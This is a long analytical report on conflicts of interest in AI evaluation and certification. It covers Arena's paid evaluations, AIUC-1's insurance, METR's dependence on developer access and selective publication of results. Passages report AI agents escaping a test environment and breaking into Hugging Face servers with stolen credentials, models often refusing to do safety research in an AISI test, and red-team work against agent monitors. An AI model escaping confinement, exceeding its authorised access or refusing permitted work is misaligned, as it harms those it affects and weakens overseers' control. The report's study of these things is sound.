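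Arconic and Kingspan held certificates from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which charges manufacturers to assess their building products. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the BBA had failed to manage the conflict between its need to attract and keep customers and its need to examine their products rigorously. The inquiry judged that the BBA's incompetence was a large part of why the manufacturers' deception succeeded. UKAS had accredited the BBA, but the inquiry found that UKAS relied too much on the candour of the organisations it assessed.

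In this case, payment and selective display made each other worse. A certifier anxious to keep its customers was less likely to demand the missing tests, and their absence made its certificates look sounder than they were. The inquiry recommended that every certificate include all supporting test results and that manufacturers hand over a product's full testing history. Changing who paid would not have been enough, since manufacturers could also have sent only the good results to a taxpayer-funded certifier.

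### Do certified companies perform better?

Certified companies often perform better than others, even under management-system standards that set no performance targets. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies to compare those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

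ISO 14001, for environmental management, is a closer parallel to AI safety because it concerns harm to outsiders. It requires a company to manage its pollution but doesn't limit the amount. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The standard has only weak means of punishing cheats, hence the title, but regular visits from an outside auditor may still have helped by making managers write down their targets and check them.

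Better-run companies may also be more likely to seek certification. Both studies try to account for this by matching companies or controlling for past pollution and compliance, but neither could assign certificates at random. Edelman found the opposite pattern among websites with TRUSTe's seal, but a certificate that takes months of work should deter more bad applicants than that seal did.

These results make it reasonable to expect some benefit from ISO/IEC 42001, but they don't measure it. Potoski and Prakash could compare emissions because American factories must report them to the government. A similar study of AI developers would need a measure of harmful model behaviour that didn't come from tests the developers chose themselves.

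### How public registers expose lapsed certificates

A company can lose its certificate and leave the logo on its website. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier must tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, and many certifiers publish searchable registers. The International Accreditation Forum, an association of accreditation bodies, set up IAF CertSearch, a database of accredited certificates from different countries. BSI's *Management System Standard Certification* requires clients to print the certificate number below the mark so that readers can check it.

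A buyer who enters the certificate number in the database of accredited certificates can see whether the certifier has suspended or withdrawn the certificate and what it covers, which might be one office or one product rather than the whole company. A certificate missing from the database may be forged or come from an unaccredited certifier, or the certifier may not have uploaded it.

Registers normally list only companies that have passed at some point, so they leave out applicants that gave up. They also don't show how many faults an auditor found or whether a company changed certifiers after a difficult audit. SOC 2 has no comparable public register, because companies usually share the reports privately with customers. Someone who doubted the trust page of DeepDelver's company would have had to ask the company for its report, which might have repeated the same claims.

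## How are the organisations that evaluate AI systems paid?

None of the seven AI evaluators compared below appears to charge a true display fee. A developer that ranks highly can usually quote the result without paying. But several evaluators sell other services to the developers they evaluate, and those that take no money from developers may still need access to unreleased models, which developers can refuse to give.

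Arena ranks AI models by users' votes, and Artificial Analysis ranks them by standard tests. The research organisations METR and Apollo Research examine whether advanced models might deceive people or escape control. The AI Security Institute is part of the British government. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies and insures AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as issuing refunds. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades developers' safety practices in its AI Safety Index.

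| Evaluator | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who controls the results | Who may advertise them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Developers and other companies that order private evaluations | Arena decides what to rank; clients order private work | Arena publishes the ranking; clients receive the private results | Developers routinely cite their public rank |
| Artificial Analysis | Subscribers, and AI companies that order private tests | Artificial Analysis decides what to rank; clients order private work | Artificial Analysis publishes its rankings; clients receive the private results | Developers cite the public results |
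| METR | Donors, plus a small European Union contract | METR and the developer agree on each assessment | METR writes the report; developers can withhold confidential material | Anyone can cite a published report; there is no badge |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI offers payment to all its outside assessors, including Apollo | The developer invites it to test unreleased models | For work under OpenAI's contract, OpenAI must approve publication | OpenAI summarises outside assessments when it releases a model |
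| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | The institute, though developers must agree to early access | The institute publishes selected findings | Anyone can cite them; there is no badge |
| AIUC | Companies that want a certificate or insurance | The company, which also picks its auditor | The company receives the report; AIUC issues the certificate | The certified company |
| AI Safety Index | The Future of Life Institute's donors | The institute, with or without the developers' consent | The institute publishes all the grades | Anyone can cite them |

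The AI Safety Index depends least on the companies it grades. Its reviewers work mainly from public information and a questionnaire, so a developer can't avoid a grade by refusing to take part. This independence also means the reviewers see much less than an evaluator with access to a developer's unreleased models and internal records.

### Which evaluators resemble the pay-to-display model?

Of the organisations that evaluate AI systems, Arena has the business most like JD Power's. Both publish free rankings and sell more detailed research to the companies they rank. JD Power also charges winners to use its award, while AI developers, including OpenAI and Google, routinely cite Arena's rankings when they launch a model, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

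In the model of Ali and colleagues, an evaluator that lets winners advertise their wins for free is giving up income. Arena may have a good reason to do so. It relies on unpaid visitors to evaluate models, so it needs a steady supply of them, and every launch announcement that mentions an Arena rank also advertises the site. A display fee would bring in money but lead to fewer mentions.

A smaller rival, Design Arena, may sell something closer to a display licence. *Design Arena*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, lists "launch-day benchmarking" among the services that developers buy, along with private evaluations and data on users' preferences. Sacra doesn't say whether developers can see a private result before deciding to pay for a public one on launch day. If they can, the second payment would work much like a display fee, but if they have to commit to both in advance,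 it would be an ordinary fee for a test.

AIUC is more like TRUSTe, which sells privacy seals. A company applies, pays for an examination and gets a certificate to show its customers. This gives AIUC an interest in having many successful applicants, even if it doesn't charge them separately to advertise the certificate.

### Arena's free ranking and paid evaluations

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was called LMArena until January 2026. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena converts the votes into scores with a method similar to chess ratings, in which beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one.

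When Arena became a company in April 2025, its users had already taken part in more than 300 tests of unreleased models, but it had no revenue until it launched a paid service, AI Evaluations, that September. The service offered developers and other businesses detailed results from Arena's community, a guaranteed delivery time, and samples of the underlying votes and comments. Clients can use the samples to verify the results (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Asplund reports in *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* that developers pay according to how many comparisons, votes and prompts an evaluation uses. Arena's fee therefore doesn't depend on how well a model performs.

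On 29 June 2026 Arena announced that the service had reached an "annualized run rate" of $100 million, up from just over $30 million the previous December. A run rate projects recent sales over a full year, so this means sales of roughly $8.3 million a month, not $100 million already earned. Anastasios Angelopoulos, the chief executive, told the news site TechCrunch that customers pay for what they use. Unlike subscribers, they could order much less the following month.

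When it launched the service, LMArena made several promises about the ranking:

- It would evaluate all models by the same method, with no preferential treatment, and would rank publicly released models without regard to any commercial interest.
- It would always reserve a "sizable portion" of its comparisons for models that are publicly available or open source.
- It would keep key datasets and basic research public, and the ranking free.
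- It would set flexible prices so that nonprofit institutions and developers of open models could also buy evaluations.

Anyone can check whether Arena has kept its promise of a free ranking, but some of its other promises are harder to check. The word "sizable" sets no minimum, and to tell whether Arena had treated all models alike, an outsider would need records of which models it showed, how often, and which votes it discarded. Arena also publishes a margin of error with each score and marks models as tied when the votes can't separate them, which makes it harder for a developer to present a trivial lead as a victory.

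The votes protect the ranking to some extent. A credit rating analyst could change an assumption to please a bank, but Arena would have to interfere with the choices of thousands of strangers who don't know which model they are judging. Arena has more discretion over which models to include, how often to show them and how many unreleased versions a developer may try.

Its customers have reason to care about those choices. According to the press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, the company works with OpenAI, Google and xAI, all of which appear in its ranking. If ten customers supplied the $100 million in equal shares, losing one would cost Arena $10 million a year, far more than Leapfrog would lose with one customer. Sacra estimates that Design Arena's annualised revenue had reached $60 million by July 2026 and says that most of it came from a few large customers.

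Angelopoulos said that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as companies such as Mercor and Scale AI, which pay people to judge models' answers. Arena has to satisfy the developers who pay it, but it also has to keep its ranking believable, because they would gain little from citing a ranking that everybody thought was for sale.

A client can benefit from paying even if Arena never favours it. According to the press release, developers use the evaluations to improve their models for "user preferences", which are what Arena's public ranking measures. Suppose two developers have equally good models and only one buys feedback showing that voters dislike its long answers. That developer can shorten them and rise in the ranking without any dishonest votes. The public also benefits if the shorter answers are more useful, but the higher rank overstates the improvement if voters merely find them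 more pleasant. Either way, the higher rank does not show that the model is safe, because visitors vote for the answer they prefer and seldom have the means to test for dangerous behaviour.

### How Artificial Analysis tests without warning

Artificial Analysis, which calls itself "the independent benchmarking company for AI", also publishes free rankings of companies that can be its customers. Web Directions' *Artificial Analysis*, a summary of an interview with the company's founders, lists two sources of revenue: research subscriptions for businesses and private tests ordered by AI companies. Subscribers want accurate advice on which model to use, and having many of them would make it less risky to offend one developer, although the summary doesn't state how much revenue comes from each source.

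The founders of Artificial Analysis began running their own tests because they distrusted the scores that developers reported. In one case, Google gave its Gemini 1.0 Ultra model more favourable prompts than OpenAI's GPT-4 when it compared the two on a test of general knowledge, according to the interview notes in *Artificial Analysis*. A developer could also cheat an outside tester by recognising its account and serving it a better model than ordinary customers get. Artificial Analysis therefore acts as a "mystery shopper" and runs tests without telling the developer, through accounts that don't use its own web address.

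Mystery shopping protects the test from the developer, but the evaluator still has an interest in pleasing clients. A mystery shopper also can't test a model before its release, when a warning would be most useful.

### How AIUC combines certification with insurance

AIUC, a venture-backed start-up, launched its AIUC-1 standard in 2025. Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, certification under AIUC-1 includes tests of an agent's behaviour. The standard has more than 50 controls and addresses dangers such as "prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, also lists unsafe use of software tools and harmful outputs among the failures to look for before the full audit.

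Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC itself is responsible for many of the tasks that ISO-style certification normally divides among several organisations.

| Task | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | ISO and IEC committees | AIUC |
| Test the AI system | Not normally part of the audit | AIUC |
| Examine documents and other evidence | The certifier | An audit firm, such as Schellman |
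| Issue the certificate | The certifier | AIUC |
| Accredit the auditors | A national accreditation body | AIUC |
| Sell insurance to certified companies | Not part of the scheme | AIUC |

AIUC had help writing the standard. Schellman, the American audit firm that also certified Anthropic's management system, describes AIUC-1 as the work of a consortium of more than 60 corporate security leaders. Companies that buy AI agents have good reason to want strict rules. But Schellman was the first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1, so it also has an interest in the standard's success.

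The company seeking certification chooses its auditor, but only one firm had accreditation in February 2026, according to a vendor's listing on AWS's online marketplace, so applicants could not yet shop around for a lenient one. As AIUC accredits more firms, they will compete for customers, and Zeltser warns that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already damaged confidence in SOC 2 reports. The scheme bars auditors from selling preparation services, so an auditor can't be paid to arrange the evidence it later examines. AIUC also carries out the technical tests itself, which gives a lenient auditor less control over the outcome than in SOC 2.

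Applicants have another way to make certification easier. AIUC-1 doesn't define an "AI agent", so the applicant decides which of its systems to submit, and with which tools and data. Suppose a software company has a simple agent that answers questions about opening hours and a riskier one that can transfer money. It could get the first certified and announce that its AI agent had passed. A buyer would have to read the scope of the certificate to find out that it didn't cover the second.

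AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, while the full audit takes place once a year. Quarterly testing is better than annual testing because a developer can replace the model inside an agent at any time. But the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results. He also notes that some controls in the safety and society sections of the standard require judgement, and that a company can satisfy them with documents alone.

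### Would AIUC pay for its own mistakes?

Critics of AIUC-1 compare it with the credit rating agencies, which inflated some ratings for the companies that paid them. Zack Korman, whom Zeltser cites, argues that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step. A company gains when more applicants pass if it writes the standard, runs the tests and sells the certificate.

AIUC's founders reply that they also sell insurance, so losses caused by certified agents would fall on AIUC. Unlike AIUC, the credit rating agencies had not promised to compensate investors when highly rated mortgage securities defaulted, though they did lose some of their reputation. An insurer that passes a dangerous agent may have to pay a claim. It also learns from claims which tests failed to predict trouble, so it has both the information and the motive to improve them.

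The insurance discourages leniency more when the policy is larger. Suppose AIUC would make $40,000 from certifying and insuring a doubtful agent, before any claims, and the policy pays up to $1 million. If the agent has a 2 per cent chance of causing a failure that uses up the whole policy, the expected claim is $20,000 and AIUC would still expect to profit by certifying it. If the chance is above 4 per cent, AIUC would do better to refuse.

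Now suppose that the failure would do $10 million of damage. At a 2 per cent chance, the expected damage is $200,000, ten times the expected claim, because AIUC would pay at most $1 million. The insurance would make AIUC stricter than a certifier with nothing at stake, but not strict enough to account for the full harm.

The policy also has to cover the kind of harm in question. An insurer might pay a customer whose agent issued the wrong refunds but exclude losses from a large cyberattack. If AIUC passed most of the risk to another insurer, it would lose less from a bad decision. If a company took the certificate without buying the insurance, AIUC would risk only its reputation.

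Even with strict standards, an insurer can charge a risky client a higher premium instead of turning it away. Two agents might then carry the same certificate even if AIUC privately considered one three times as likely to cause a claim. AIUC would have a strong reason to measure that difference accurately, but no comparable reason to publish it. Someone choosing between the two agents could learn more from their premiums than from their certificates.

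These arguments are about incentives, and AIUC-1 is too new for its record to settle them. Researchers were able to re-check the work of the Gujarat auditors and TRUSTe. A similar study of AIUC-1 would compare later failures among certified agents and similar uncertified agents, and would separately test whether the insured ones did better.

### Why free evaluations can still depend on the developer

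A developer can have power over an evaluator it never pays, because only the developer can provide access to an unreleased AI model. Even when developers agree to provide access, outside evaluators usually get limited time and information. CHOICE can buy a washing machine anonymously, and Artificial Analysis can open an account under another name, but neither method works for a model that hasn't been released.

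METR has gone further than most evaluators to avoid depending financially on AI companies. It says that it has not accepted funding from them and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. Its money comes from foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, with a small part from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. However, developers give it "significant free tokens", so it can run their models without paying the usual charge.

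With $71 million, METR could probably pay for the tokens it gets free for public models. It could also replace a donor who left. But if OpenAI refuses to share an unreleased model, no donor can supply it. Testing another company's model wouldn't make up for the refusal, because the public would still know nothing about OpenAI's.

In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its first tests of unreleased models as informal pilots. It wanted formal arrangements and commitments on access but did not yet have them.

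The terms on which developers grant access can also affect what the public learns. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers all its outside assessors payment, in money or free use of its models, and that some decline. OpenAI never makes payment depend on the results, which removes the main problem with a contingent fee. However, assessors must sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish.

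OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the contract excerpts it released give it broader control. They require its written approval before any publication, without listing permissible reasons for refusal, and treat an assessor's own findings as OpenAI's confidential information if they come from an unreleased model. OpenAI has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, a security company. Assessors can therefore publish, but readers also need to know how many reports OpenAI has changed or stopped.

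METR negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning. They could veto the release of their own confidential information but had no right to approve the final report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits in response.

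Even so, METR described several ways in which it had accommodated the companies:

- A company could leave silently at any time before it approved the use of its confidential information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise their own information, and METR noted this publicly only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.
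- It tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies.

METR explained that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". It stands by its conclusions, and some of these choices are defensible in any report, since an evaluator should be reluctant to publish a claim it can't defend. Still, the right to leave silently creates the same problem as a missing badge, because readers couldn't tell if a fifth company had joined and left after seeing unfavourable results. The report also avoided comparing the four companies, so it would be little help to a buyer who wanted to choose the safest.

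METR can't freely correct a developer's misleading public statement, because METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) instructs staff not to use non-public information to comment on developers. Developers would share much less without such a rule, but the rule means that the outsiders who know most about an unreleased model may have to stay silent while its developer advertises it as safe.

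### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

An evaluator also depends on the developer's staff to answer its questions and tell it what records exist. That kind of access came into dispute after OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information for a task. OpenAI asked METR to investigate.

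METR took no payment for its investigation of the OpenAI/Hugging Face hacking incident, according to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a repost of the opening of METR's report under a Spanish title. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They studied the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Their remit did not include OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs.

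METR published its findings in late August. On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives their accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only orally, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)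 reported that Balesni believed the company had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors "much more limited access and scope". They also said the abrupt dismissals had made other employees afraid to speak.

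OpenAI rejected this account. It said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in.

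The two sides disagree about the reason, and neither has published evidence that would settle it. OpenAI has not described the violations in detail, and Korbak's account rests on a private conversation. A developer can legitimately dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even an evaluator's main contact. But whatever the real reason was, employees who believe Korbak's account may now hesitate to tell an evaluator something it hasn't asked about.

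OpenAI did not cut METR off altogether. On 22 October, METR published the results of another project, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new weaknesses. The work may have taken place before the dismissals, so its publication doesn't show whether OpenAI's staff have since become more guarded with METR.

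## Which AI test results reach the public?

Arena publishes a score for every released model it ranks, but developers can also test unreleased models there and keep the results private. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how much this private testing distorts the ranking. They used data from 2 million "battles" (Arena's contests between two anonymous models) involving 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 battles and recorded how the models identified themselves.

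In March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on Arena's main site and another 16 in Arena's separate ranking of models that interpret images. Meta could compare voters' scores for all its variants, but the public saw the score of only one model. That model entered the ranking in second place, according to the revised abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Google had 10 private variants on the main site between January and March 2025.

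Some of the researchers had a stake in the matter because they work for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of their models less often than rival models. Arena replied that any developer could test models privately, under a policy it had published in March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere evaluate nine unreleased models since January 2025. Both sides agree that developers tested many variants and that Arena published scores only for the models that developers released, but they disagree about how much this matters.

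### How much the best of many gains by luck

Every Arena score contains some error, because it depends on which people happened to vote and what they asked. If a developer submits ten equally good variants, the variants will get different scores, and the highest will on average exceed their true quality by about 1.5 standard deviations, a measure of the typical error. A bank that picks the better of two honest credit ratings gains in the same way, but a developer with 27 variants has many more scores to choose from.

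Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to Arena twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the gap was statistical noise because the margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but a developer that can choose which of two scores to publish benefits from that noise.

The size of the benefit is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues' summary of their simulation says that choosing the best of ten variants raised the score by about 100 points, but elsewhere in the paper they give a gain of about 50 points for the best of 20. Arena mainly objected that these numbers depend on how widely the simulated scores vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of 65 points, far more than the voting error in Arena's scores.

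Arena's simulation produced a gain of about 11 points from 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes. This implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so it would be about 8.5 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena now requires. The table uses these figures to estimate the gain from luck alone, assuming the variants are equally good and their errors are unrelated.

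| Variants tested | Best score above the true value, in standard deviations | Gain with 3,000 votes each | Gain with 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 points | 13 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 points | 17 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 points | 19 points |

A model with an 11-point lead should win about 51.6 per cent of its battles against the lower-ranked model, compared with 64 per cent for a 100-point lead. Luck alone can therefore reorder nearly equal models, but it can't make a poor model look excellent.

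On tests with a fixed set of questions, related variants gain even less from luck because they tend to get the same questions wrong. Yang and Chen (2026) calculated in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that 27 related variants need the same statistical allowance as 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how similar they are. They also examined 394 claims that one model was better than the one ranked just below it on the Open LLM Leaderboard, another public ranking. In 391 cases, the gap was too small to support the claim even if nobody had tested variants in private.

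The top score on a ranking is likely to be too high even when every developer submits only one model, because the winner is usually both good and lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SOTA or Luck?* by repeatedly drawing random samples of a test's tasks and ranking the models again on each sample. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the two leading models had scored 79.2 per cent, which Xu and colleagues estimate was about 0.9 points too high. The record on that test rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. The researchers could not reliably tell the top 13 of the 173 models apart.

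### When the chosen variant really is better

A developer's variants usually differ, so the one with the best score may really be better. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, its technical note on the simulation, Arena argues that selecting the best variant isn't bias, because rankings are partly meant to help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger Cohere model that had done about equally well in the company's own tests. Arena's voters scored them 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models in between, and some of that difference was probably real.

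But the voters' favourite may not be the best model for other purposes. Meta advertised the second-place score of "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a Llama 4 model it had customised to appeal to human voters, but released a different version to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Arena then published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, in which The Decoder (2025) found long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When Arena added the public version, it ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. That 30-place difference is too large to attribute to a few points of luck.

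Private testing also gives developers data about what voters like. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's battles, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. When they raised the Arena share of a model's training data from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters, though it does show that a model can improve at Arena-style questions without becoming much better in general.

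### What Arena's current rules fix

Arena responded to the criticism in 2025 by promising to label a model's score as provisional until 2,000 people had voted after the model's release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Since 30 April 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, has extended the label, now "preliminary", to every model that a developer tested anonymously before release.

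Fresh votes remove luck because the developer can't select them. If Arena still counts the private votes, an 11-point gain from 3,000 of them would shrink to about 7 points after 2,000 fresh votes and to 1 point after 30,000. If Arena drops the private votes, the gain disappears at once, although the new score still has a margin of error.

| Possible distortion | Arena's rule in April 2026 | What can still happen |
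|---|---|---|
| A lucky private score carries over to the public ranking | The score stays preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive | The policy gives no number for "enough", and developers can advertise a preliminary rank at launch |
| A developer releases a different model from the one tested | For early releases on Arena, the developer must confirm in writing that the two are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ | Someone has to notice the difference |
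| A developer stops a test that is going badly | Arena will not pause or end the test of a public model | A developer can withdraw an unreleased model at any time |
| A developer tests many variants and releases the voters' favourite | All developers may do this if Arena has room | The number of variants and the losers' scores stay private |
| Arena quietly stops showing some models | Arena lists every model it retires from battles | Arena still decides which to retire |

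The rules deal well with luck and with Meta's substitution. They still let developers choose which results to make public, because Arena gives the results for unreleased models only to the developer. Arena also still shares the conversations with the developer, so a company with many variants can learn more about what voters like than a company with one.

In its first reply to the study, Arena stressed that it published a score only for the model a developer released. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that this didn't answer the complaint about developers choosing the best of many variants. He wanted a footnote beside each top score giving the number of variants the developer had tried and their scores. Readers could then tell a developer whose models all did well from one that had a single success in 21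 attempts. Yang and Chen also want rankings to include the number of candidates and evidence that the developer had fixed the list before seeing any results, much as medical researchers register trials in advance.

### Why safety results are harder to check

Developers usually publish safety results in a system card, a report released with the model that covers its abilities, tests and risks. The developer decides which tests to run and how much to disclose about them. Nobody can check most of these results by asking thousands of volunteers to vote.

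The luck that inflates an Arena score can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a developer has ten candidate versions of a model, each of which gives a harmful answer to 2 per cent of dangerous requests. It tests each version with 1,000 such requests and releases the one that gives the fewest harmful answers, typically about 13. The developer might not mean to mislead anyone, but the system card would report a rate of 1.3 per cent when the true rate is 2 per cent. Fresh votes would eventually correct an Arena score, but the system card's figure stays wrong unless somebody tests the chosen version again.

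Outside evaluators can repeat a test, but they often need the developer's cooperation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information. OpenAI's assessors, for example, need the company's approval for their reports. Someone who reads only the published version can't tell whether a negative finding has been softened or left out.

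Developers also write their own summaries of outside evaluators' work. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, includes findings by the evaluator Eleos AI Research. Anthropic later corrected that part of the card to match the latest version of Eleos's report, and recorded the change in a list of revisions. Readers could compare the two accounts because Eleos had its own report.

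A developer can also prevent an unfavourable result by not allowing the test. In September 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. According to the *Financial Times*, the decision caused concern inside the British government. The refusal left the public without a government result from before the launch, though it isn't evidence that the model was dangerous. Some evaluators also told Axios that they were getting far less time to study models before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

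Developers sometimes publish results that reflect badly on them. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged that they posed no significant safety risk in that model but that the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". But the public cannot tell how many other errors Anthropic found and considered too minor to report.

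### HireVue's audit in 2021

Companies were advertising outside audits of AI before system cards became common. In January 2021 HireVue, an American company whose software assesses job applicants from video interviews, publicised an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing. HireVue said the audit had found that its assessments worked as advertised with regard to fairness and bias.

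Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution researcher who read the audit, objected in *Fast Company* that it covered only one narrow use of the software. It had not examined the facial analysis or the predictions of employees' performance that critics had attacked. HireVue said at the same time that it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments. But because HireVue wrote the publicity, an employer who saw only the announcement could have concluded that the auditor had cleared all of the company's products, even if the auditor had not inflated any finding.

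### Whether the tested version is the released one

Evaluators who test a model before its release often work with a snapshot, a copy saved while the developer is still changing the model. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two models often refused to take part in safety research. One of the two was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, which they labelled "Opus 4.5 Preview" to distinguish it from the released model. AISI later ran similar tests on snapshots of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

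The label shows what the evaluators tested, but not what the developer changed afterwards. For example, further training might make a model less likely to refuse, so that it does research the snapshot had declined to do. The evaluators would have to repeat the test to find out whether it did that research honestly.

A result can also go out of date after release. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, May 2026) reported that AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview about a month after the launch. The new version was better at hacking than the earlier one. In three of ten attempts, it broke all the way through "Cooling Tower", a simulated computer network that no model had completed before. Because both versions were called Mythos Preview, someone relying on the earlier result would have underestimated what the newer one could do.

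AISI has studied more than 30 advanced systems since 2023 and summarizes the main trends in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. This summary can help a government track how fast dangerous abilities are improving, but a buyer choosing between two models needs the results for each, with the exact version and date.

### How much developers leave out

Researchers can measure what AI developers disclose more easily than what they withhold. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information, from their training data to their models' effects on society. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

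The researchers changed both the questions and the list of companies in 2025, so part of the fall may be due to a harder test. The individual findings are more useful here than the average. Companies usually reported many evaluations of their main models but gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat them, and only some gave outside evaluators access before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer in training.

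In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared developers' reports with outside evaluations on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. They scored each one from 0 to 3 per subject, giving 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result without enough context, and 3 for a detailed account. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

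This gap probably makes developers look worse than they are. Academics who publish a paper on bias have chosen that subject, but the researchers checked every developer's release report for all seven subjects and gave a zero for each one missing. They also left out joint evaluations with AISI, METR and Apollo Research, which deal with other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so the scores are of little use for judging how openly developers report those dangers.

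The study's interviews are better evidence of deliberate silence. Ten people who worked for AI developers explained, anonymously, why their organisations did or didn't report results. One said that firms published nothing about their environmental impact because the topic was sensitive and they feared the figures would embarrass them. Another said evaluations often went ahead only if they helped sell the product, affected business results or met a legal requirement. Developers' reporting of their environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. They had managed to report it before, so technical difficulty doesn't explain the decline. Other gaps may have a more innocent explanation, as several interviewees complained that there were no good tests for some social harms.

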